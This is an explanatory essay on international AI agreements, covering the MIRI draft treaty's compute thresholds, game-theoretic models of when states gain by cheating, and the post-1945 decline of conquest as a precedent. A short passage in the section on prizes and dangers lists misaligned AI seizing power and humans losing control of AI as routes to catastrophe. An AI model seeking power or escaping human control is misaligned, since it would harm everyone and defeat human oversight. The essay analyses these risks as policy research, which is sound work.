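# Designing international AI agreements so that violating them never pays off

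## What is an AI agreement, and what counts as breaking one?

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence. A compute agreement limits the specialised chips and the calculations that developers need to train an AI system. Training is the long computation that sets the system's internal parameters. A deployment agreement limits what people may do with finished systems, who may run them, or at what scale. For example, a promise that no AI will launch a strike without a human decision is a deployment agreement.

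Under both kinds, a state may do better, or think it will, by breaking the limits while everyone else keeps them. This is an old problem in arms control. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that Washington may lose a strategic advantage if American laboratories slow down and China does not. If Beijing restrains its developers while suspecting that American laboratories are continuing in secret, it has every reason to cheat. Wagman concludes that restraint makes sense for either state only when it is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

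### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk, but they have no binding limit on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that those talks did not cover US export controls on chips. Presidents Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

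The U.S.-China summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next session due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI"; both appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

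The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a sort of deployment limit, but by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Chips, which a compute agreement would regulate, came up in Shenzhen mainly as a point of conflict. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big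 unresolved disputes.

A group of countries and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken commitments as loose as these. The only texts precise enough to violate are proposals.

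### A draft treaty and its numbers

The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a complete agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. Four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is an American research group that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they treat their numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

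Most of those numbers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of basic arithmetic operations. The rest are in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| New training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, listed techniques only |
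| New training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Cluster of linked chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The chip limit makes it slow to reach the training ban on an unmonitored cluster. The largest cluster that may go unmonitored has 16 H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate, its owner could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP undetected in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule doesn't affect most hobbyists.

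The ban would set its threshold below the amount of compute developers had already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by the middle of that year. Many of these are free to download and nobody can recall them, so the agreement would separately limit training them further.

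Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while the operations used in training can be counted in advance. Frontier training also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few firms can make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those processors depend on, and two or three companies dominate high-speed memory. The draft's commentary acknowledges that China is building its own supply chain, which would make production less concentrated each year.

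Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and the amount needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. If that pace held, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. A state could breach these articles by letting someone publish a paper. Such restrictions are much vaguer than a FLOP limit and harder to police, since a small project may need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

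The draft limits deployment much less than training. Owners could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, partly because, according to Scher and colleagues, inspectors can detect the training of a new model far more easily than dangerous use of an existing one. They could leave the harder task aside because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through their own work. That judgement is now dated. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for a slower pace, and Wagman recounts that he cited the way AI was speeding up its own development. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control its use as well as its training. An agreement signed now would probably need to limit both.

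### Four acts that look alike

Under the MIRI draft, any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's motive. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus whether a breach has happened. Read literally, this rule means that a formal finding against either country would need that country's own vote. The draft softens this by letting each power run its own verification and letting any party act alone on credible evidence, but in practice the most important accusations would still be one government's claim against another's denial.

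Four different acts can then bring a state into conflict with such a treaty, and they call for different answers.

A secret violation is a breach that the state hopes nobody will notice, such as an undeclared cluster, chips diverted from a factory, or a forbidden training run passed off as routine service. It must be detected before anyone can respond to it. Sometimes the government may not know about the violation, because a company on its territory has broken the rules. The draft obliges a government that discovers such a run to report and stop it, so an honest state can avoid blame, while a state that lets the run continue becomes a violator itself.

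In an open breakout, a state stops hiding its violation. It expels or ignores the inspectors and trains as fast as it can. Everyone knows within hours, so the main concern is breakout time, which is how long the violator needs, from its first breach, to gain an advantage that others can no longer undo. The draft takes a considerable risk here by leaving large data centres standing. On the same assumptions as before, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 threshold in about three hours and could finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Nobody knows how large a run superintelligence would take, so these figures do not give a breakout time, but they show how little the ban itself slows a state that violates it openly. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.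 They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that good verification and political will can stop a breakout without it.

A state that withdraws lawfully does not violate the agreement. Arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave when extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the draft keeps that right, but it requires twelve months' notice where the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Unusually, the departing state must also use that year to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A state that gives notice but keeps its chips is openly breaking out of the agreement. Without this rule, a government could join, build up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leave with it. For the same reason, the draft presumes approval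 for chip sales between members but requires the council to approve each sale of chipmaking machinery.

Some states will never join. A treaty does not ordinarily bind a country that has not consented to it, so it makes little sense to call these states violators. Yet one outsider with enough chips could undo the agreement. The draft addresses this mainly by limiting outsiders' access to chips. Members may own and make chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. Outsiders could still rent computing time in members' monitored data centres. The draft would also permit members to act against a dangerous project in any country, including one that had not signed, and to use force as a last resort.

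### What decides whether violation pays

Whether a state is better off breaking an agreement depends on what it would gain, how likely others are to find out in time, how likely they are to respond, and how much their response would harm it.

The gain from breaking an agreement is how much better off a state's leaders expect to be than if they kept it. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to defect illusory because they think a race to superintelligence destroys the winner along with everyone else. A government that shared this view would see no gain in defecting. But Scher and colleagues write their enforcement terms for leaders who do not share it, and an agreement has to deter those leaders whether or not their expectations are correct. Fear can inflate the expected gain as much as ambition can, since a state that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat only to avoid coming second.

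The chance of discovery matters only up to the breakout time, because finding a hidden data centre after its work is done is no use. Discovery also doesn't guarantee a response. Other governments may doubt the evidence, depend on the violator for trade, or wait for somebody else to take on the burden of responding. The violator loses something only if they act, for example by imposing sanctions or cutting off chip supplies. A severe penalty therefore deters very little when either discovery or response is unlikely. Wagman would settle for making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance becomes the rational choice. This is sensible, but it assumes that someone will be willing to impose the penalty.

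Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens violators with a penalty afterwards, such as the loss of export markets. Deterrence by denial makes a violation unlikely to succeed, so there is little to gain from trying. The MIRI draft uses both. Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans are punishments. Gathering chips into a few known buildings is mainly denial, because others can watch those buildings and, if necessary, disable them before a forbidden run finishes. Requiring a country to surrender its chips when it withdraws is also a form of denial.

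The balance between the two should probably depend on the kind of agreement. A state that breaks a deployment limit, for instance by letting AI choose military targets unsupervised, may gain only gradually, and others may be able to punish it at any point. But if a state breaks a compute limit and obtains superintelligence, it may become too powerful for anyone to punish, in which case the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it.

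## When would a state gain by breaking an AI agreement?

A state may comply with an agreement even though it would gain now by violating it, because it expects to lose more later from retaliation. Game theorists study this choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. In an AI agreement, cooperating means complying with the limits.

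Suppose two states have an AI agreement, and each gets a payoff of T = 5 if it violates while the other complies, R = 3 if both comply, P = 1 if both violate, and 0 if it complies alone. Each state then gains by violating whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if the other violates. If they choose only once, both violate and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by complying.

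### Retaliation over many years

Now suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each complies until the other violates, then violates for ever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. How well it deters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a state gives to next year's payoffs relative to this year's. A state with δ = 0.9 values a payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff now.

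Complying for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Violating brings T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

With the payoffs above, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state with δ = 0.9 values compliance at 30 and violation at 14, so it complies. An impatient state with δ = 0.25 values compliance at 4 and violation at about 5.3, so it violates the agreement.

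This assumes that the other side notices and retaliates within a year. If retaliation takes n years, the violator collects T each year until then, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5, so slow detection makes violation more attractive, as impatience does. A state with a yearly δ of 0.8 is deterred if retaliation takes three years (0.8³ is about 0.51) but not if it takes four (0.8⁴ is about 0.41).

The states must also not know when the game will end. In a known last round, neither state has any future cooperation to lose, so both violate. Because both will violate in the last round anyway, neither can deter a violation in the round before by threatening to retaliate. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the states don't cooperate even in the first.

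The repeated game is a reasonable picture of many deployment agreements, where a violator gains only gradually.

### When one violation can end the contest

This model fits a compute agreement meant to prevent superintelligence much less well. Suppose a violator has a chance w of winning the contest, after which it collects T every year and nobody can retaliate. The condition for compliance then becomes δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the same payoffs and w = 0.4, a state needs a δ of at least 0.83 to comply. Once w reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because punishment is too unlikely to deter a violation.

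Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, include this kind of ending in their model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In the model, two countries each choose either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance of coming first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

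If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the danger it creates lowers each country's payoff by c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so both accelerate if c is below 2.4. If c exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable. A race is stable because once one country accelerates, both bear the loss, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. This assumes that two racers create no more danger than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations.

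In a second version, the countries choose again each round and earn smaller returns from AI along the way, and each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. While AGI seems remote, these smaller returns matter most, and the threat of retaliation can keep both countries cautious if mutual caution brings higher returns before then than a mutual race. As AGI's arrival becomes more likely, cooperation depends increasingly on the single comparison of gain and danger. A government that expects superintelligence in a year has much less reason to fear retaliation than one that expects it in twenty years.

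### A model of two powers

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out a model made for AI agreements. The guarantees of the title are proposed security processors, attached to AI chips, that could prove to foreigners how someone had used a chip or block forbidden uses. In an appendix they ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement that relied on these devices. They assume that when one power discovers a violation it abandons the limits too, and the two race. The model has four quantities:

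- U(C) is the value to each power of an agreement that both keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1 and measure everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great war or a loss of control over AI. Both then get 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that violates first goes on to win the race.

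Losing the race is also worth 0. The first violator therefore gains only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins, so the agreement holds when

**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.**

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The first two terms then multiply to 1.35, so a state gains by cheating only if P(W|D), its chance of winning if it cheats, is above 1/1.35, or 74 per cent. If U(W) is 2, the product is 1.8 and the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

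A sufficiently dangerous race would deter even a state certain to win it. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality shows that this happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The two expressions agree at U(W) = 2, but at U(W) = 5 theirs gives 20 per cent instead of the correct 80 per cent. This error does not affect their 74 per cent figure.

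| Value of winning, U(W) | Highest safe P(W\|D) if P(doom) is 10% | Highest safe P(W\|D) if P(doom) is 30% | P(doom) above which violation never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 80% |

In the lower rows of the table, verification alone is not enough to deter a violation. If two equal powers discover each other's violations at once, the race starts level and the violator still has about a 50 per cent chance of winning. A violation therefore pays wherever the table gives a limit below 50 per cent, even though the other side sees it immediately. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, this happens once winning is worth about 2.2 times as much as the agreement. Beyond that point, better inspection cannot save the agreement unless the other side can respond in a way that harms the violator more than joining the race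 would.

Whether the agreement holds thus depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double this because the respondents allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, whereas P(doom) in the model is the risk if states do not. This seems fair, though the estimate is based on the beliefs of researchers rather than presidents.

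The value of 1.5 for winning is more doubtful. Aarne and Petrie present it as a compromise between two kinds of state. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has gains little from victory, so its U(W) is near 1. A state that values every extra unit of territory and resources equally would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on its share under the agreement. If its U(W) were 10 and the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent, an 11 per cent chance of winning would be enough to tempt it to break the agreement. The example is stable largely because it assumes that states are only fairly modest in their ambitions.

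The hardware could also change the odds. If the chips only report violations, both powers keep large stocks of unrestricted chips and can respond quickly, so P(W|D) stays near one half. But both could then use those stocks for forbidden work at once, which would make the race more dangerous. If the chips block forbidden work, the agreement is harder to break, but a state that secretly got around the block would have a higher chance of winning because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

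### If losing is survivable

Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Defeat should then be worth more than catastrophe, which makes a failed violation less bad than they assume. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0 and their other numbers stay the same, the highest chance of winning at which a state still wouldn't gain by violating falls from 74 to 61 per cent. If U(W) is also 2, it falls to 41 per cent, so a state with an even chance of winning would gain by violating.

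The two values probably move together, though. A winner that left its rival with half of what the rival had would usually take less for itself. If losing is worth 0.5 and winning only 1.2, the limit rises to 87 per cent. A power could therefore make violation less attractive by showing that no winner would use AI to destroy the loser, if others believed it. Patell and Guest (2026) consider such a strategy for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint*, and argue that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. A state that ignores this risk of seeking dominance will overestimate what it gains by cheating.

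In the model, a very high P(doom) also means that a state could not gain by violating the agreement, however large its advantage. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic. A state far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully, which would lower the danger enough for it to gain by violating. The "never pays" column in the table is therefore too optimistic for states that expect to get far ahead.

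### Fear of coming second

So far the compliant state has been certain that its rival complies. In practice it has to guess, and it does badly if it complies while its rival cheats. In an essay for Fortune (2026), Babic and Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that his partner will help goes after the rabbit. Babic and Wong think the stag for Washington and Beijing is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

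Aarne and Petrie's numbers can be used to calculate how much distrust an agreement can survive. If U(W) stays at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, and whoever violates first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the first violator has an expected utility of 0.945, just short of the 1 it would get if both states complied. The state it cheats expects only about 0.4. If both violate at the same moment and have even chances of winning, each expects 0.675. On these numbers, a state should comply only if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to cheat is below 17 per cent. If faster detection cuts the first violator's chance of winning to 60 per cent, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. Verification thus deters ambitious states and also reassures those that would cheat only out of fear, which may be the more useful effect.

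A state deciding whether to join makes much the same calculation, except that one power may start ahead. Aarne and Petrie think that, with plausible values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still sign. With their main values it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. The leader would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 per cent, or if the weaker power offered concessions that made the agreement worth 8 per cent more. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, therefore argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is.

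But the trailing state may not want a truce that suits the leader. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If that's right, an agreement that freezes the present order may be worth 1 to Washington and much less to Beijing. The draft paper *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a leader that shares some of its technology in return for a laggard's restraint. Whether the bargain can hold depends critically on the size of the gap between them, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large.

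### Adding a penalty short of collapse

Aarne and Petrie also assume that any discovered breach ends the whole agreement, which hurts the innocent side too. If the first violator has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, its rival's expected payoff is only 0.54, compared with 1 under the agreement. A government that finds one undeclared cluster may well decide not to start a race over it, and a violator that expects this can cheat in small steps.

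Aarne and Petrie recognise that breaches range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre. They think an agreement could recover from a violation that had not given the offender too large an advantage, for example if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a time. But if offenders could return to the agreement without penalty, a state could gain from an undetected violation and would lose nothing if it was caught. An agreement therefore needs penalties that stop short of ending it.

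The following sum adds one. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, and no published model supplies it. Compliance is still worth 1.

- G is the violator's payoff if no response comes in time. It already allows for the danger of catastrophe.
- S is what the violator loses, compared with compliance, if a response does come in time. It ends up with 1 − S.
- d is the chance that others detect the violation in time.
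- r is the chance that they respond once they have detected it.

A timely response comes with probability d × r, so a violation is worth (1 − d × r) × G + d × r × (1 − S) on average. This is less than 1, and violation fails to pay, when

**d × r > (G − 1)/(G − 1 + S).**

| G | S | Needed chance of a timely response, d × r | Needed r if d is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 63% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 77% | 85% |
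| 5 | 0.3 | 93% | Not possible |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 89% |

A loss of 0.3 means that the violator gains nothing from the violation and ends up 30 per cent worse off than if it had complied. If success would double its payoff, others must be at least 77 per cent likely to detect the violation and respond in time to deter it. If they detect nine violations in ten, they must respond in time to about 85 per cent of those they detect. With a prize of 5, even responding to every detected violation would not be enough, because one violation in ten goes undetected.

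A loss of 1 takes away everything the agreement was worth to the violator, and it lowers the chance of detection and response needed to deter a state with G = 2 to 50 per cent. Few penalties short of war are likely to be that severe, though how much sanctions hurt a state is an empirical question. Harsher penalties also cannot easily make up for a reluctance to respond. If others detect 90 per cent of violations but respond to only half of those, deterring a state with G = 2 requires a loss of more than 1.2.

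The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty, S, to the extra gain from cheating, G − 1. Halving the extra gain therefore lowers the threshold exactly as much as doubling the penalty. If G = 2 and S = 0.3, either change lowers the required chance of a response from 77 to 63 per cent. This is an argument for deterrence by denial, and a strong one where the penalty is already close to the most that others would impose.

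Treating d and r as fixed makes the calculation too favorable to the enforcers. A violator will choose the breach that is hardest to detect and the moment when others least want to act. The estimate should therefore use the values of d and r for the violator's best plan, which will be lower than the average.

### How large are the prize and the danger?

Those who think the gains from AGI outweigh the danger expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against this view but first sets out the case for it, which is that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it will gain this advantage, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that rivals are already racing or soon will be. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which warned that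 "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters add that aligned AGI, meaning AGI that acts as its users intend, could cure diseases and speed up economic growth. In that case, each year of restraint delays those benefits, which makes the agreement less valuable than it seems.

This argument mixes two motives that lead to different values of U(W). A government that wants to win only so that its rival cannot would get most of what it wants from a reliable agreement, so its U(W) is little more than 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the wish to stop a rival dominating counts equally in favour of cooperation. A government that wants to dominate has a much higher U(W), because an agreement cannot give it dominance. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological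 dominance". Official slogans are weak evidence of what leaders would risk, but anyone designing an agreement for a state that meant this literally should plan for the lower rows of the tables.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state would gain less from a lead in AI than it seems. A decisive advantage may require a very long lead, and leads are hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, train their own systems on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre. Armies also need large numbers of weapons, which take time to build however good the software is. If AI sped up its own improvement, a small lead could become a huge one, but they argue that this would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

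They list several ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Misaligned AI could seize power, someone could misuse AI that works as intended, and a rival that feared defeat could start a preventive war. Societies could also break down under a series of disruptions, or gradually hand power to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. A race would make the others more likely too, because laws and institutions cannot adapt as fast as AI research advances.

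They express the argument as a series of payoff tables. In the first, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers of a race lower the 2 to 1, but racing still gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Doubts about decisive advantage then lower the 4 to 3, so racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. Finally, the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

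The final step puts restraint clearly ahead, but it assumes much of what an agreement would have to achieve, since restraint is worth 5 only if cooperation or deterrence works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They also ask readers to consider the order of the payoffs, not their size, so the tables can't be used to work out how strong enforcement must be. The tables do show that a state need not be altruistic to prefer restraint. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

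In all four tables, a state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, with a payoff of 1 or 2 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure of this, because human extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's victory. If leaders thought a mutual race was worse than losing, restraint would be the better choice in the final table whatever the rival did. Few governments seem to think this way. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in September that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down.

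### When leaders disagree about the danger

In the RAND model, both countries have the same view of the danger. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work include differing perceptions, and their absence may be the model's most important omission. Suppose two powers both value winning at 2 and a first violator has a 60 per cent chance of winning. One government puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent, so it values violation at 2 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.84, and prefers to comply. The other puts the risk at 5 per cent, so it values violation at 1.14 and prefers to cheat.

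The worried government would rather keep the agreement, but if it understands how its rival sees the risk, it expects the rival to cheat. It would get 0.56 by waiting for the rival to cheat first and 0.84 by cheating first itself, so it too has a reason to break the agreement. In that case, the agreement's stability depends on its least worried member.

Talking about the danger may not reconcile the two views. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A government that suspects this will discount even sincere warnings from a rival. Evidence it can check itself, such as the results of its own tests on its own models, would probably be more persuasive.

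Penalties can partly make up for failed persuasion, but enforcers have to make them strong enough to deter a sceptical government. Suppose an unanswered violation is certain to win a race worth 2, and a timely response costs the violator 0.3. The government that sees a 30 per cent risk has a G of 1.4, and a 57 per cent chance of a response deters it. The government that sees a 5 per cent risk has a G of 1.9, so deterring it takes a 75 per cent chance.

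## Did conquest decline after 1945 because it stopped paying?

Rules on AI are too new to show how states treat a prohibition they are tempted to violate, so the evidence has to come from older rules. The ban on conquest has a longer record than most. For centuries a state that won a war could keep the territory it had taken, and other states accepted the new border. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and the UN Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force against any state's territory. Attempts to take over whole countries then became rare. If conquest declined because states no longer gained from it, that would be an encouraging precedent for an AI agreement. But states continued to seize smaller pieces of land, and several possible causes of the decline appeared at about the same time.

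### What declined

In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), Zacher argued that states had largely stopped changing borders by force because they had come to accept a norm against it. A norm is a rule that states expect one another to follow and feel they must justify breaking. By Zacher's count, territory changed hands in 27 per cent of conflicts between 1951 and 2000, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in earlier half-centuries.

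Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, assembled a more comprehensive dataset of conquest attempts, defined as seizures of territory that a state means to keep, whether a whole country or an uninhabited island. Altman found that attempts to take entire states did become rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. With consistent coding rules, the share of conflicts in which territory changed hands fell only to 59 per cent, not to 27. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's new book *Taking Territory*, reports 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about five every three years.

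The method of conquest also changed. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then occupied large territories. Today they more often seize a small area quickly and hope the other side will accept the loss rather than fight, a tactic called a fait accompli. They increasingly choose areas with no inhabitants or no soldiers, where a fight is unlikely. Altman still calls each seizure a gamble, and many wars since 1945 began when one went wrong.

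O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, collects Altman's figures on targets together with other researchers' counts of how wars begin and end:

| What researchers counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest attempts on unpopulated territory | 28% before 1980 | 60% after 1980 |
| Conquest attempts on undefended territory | 31% before 1980 | 60% after 1980 |
| Peace accords that restored the old borders after one side had captured land | Under 5% before 1919 | Over 90% after 1970 |
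| Wars that a state formally declared | About 65% in the 19th century | 9% after 1945, none after 1972 |
| Wars between states that ended with a peace treaty | Over 70% before 1950 | 15% after 1950 |

Altman regards the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline, but that decline is disputed. O'Mahoney cites another study that found no long-run fall in how often states start conflicts and no fall in how deadly wars are. The claim that states now rarely fight for large territories is therefore safer than the claim that they rarely fight.

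### The law, and the refusal to recognise conquests

Altman finds that seizures of small, empty and unguarded places have not declined. The UN Charter forbids small seizures as well as large ones, so both should have declined if states had simply come to obey the law. States therefore seem to be avoiding acts likely to start a war, rather than acts that change a border. Altman concludes that most of the evidence for the effect of the norm against conquest does not hold up against the new data.

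A second version of the legal explanation relies on consequences instead of obedience. Governments can refuse to recognise a conquest, meaning they do not treat the land as lawfully the conqueror's. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro found that almost all the unrecognised transfers of territory made between 1929 and 1949 were later reversed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those years include the defeat of Germany, Italy and Japan, whose conquests the Allies undid by force. For example, the United States and the League of Nations both refused to recognise Japan's seizure of Manchuria, but Japan held the region until it lost the war in 1945.

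Recognition has some value to a conqueror. O'Mahoney compares Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 with its earlier war against China, which ended in 1895 with a treaty that gave Japan Taiwan, other territory and 200 million taels of silver. Russia, Germany and France objected to one of the gains because it threatened their own plans for expansion, and Japan gave it up for another 30 million taels. Nobody disputed a victor's right to impose terms. By 1931 other states did dispute it, so a treaty forced on China would have been worth much less.

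Since the Second World War, refusing recognition has made conquests less useful to those who hold them, but has seldom reversed them. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Turkish Cypriots later declared a republic in the north. Only Turkey recognises it, so it cannot trade directly with the European Union, but it still exists. O'Mahoney counts 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which governments considered withholding recognition after a use of force. In ten of them, governments continued to withhold it. Sometimes governments accept the conqueror's justification instead. When India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, it presented this as the end of colonial rule, and the dispute faded quickly.

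In O'Mahoney's broader explanation, war stopped being an accepted way to settle disputes, and states adapted to this without becoming peaceful. They describe their wars as something else, as Russia did when it called the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". They also choose acts that look less like war, such as landing on an empty island. Other governments refuse to treat the results as lawful.

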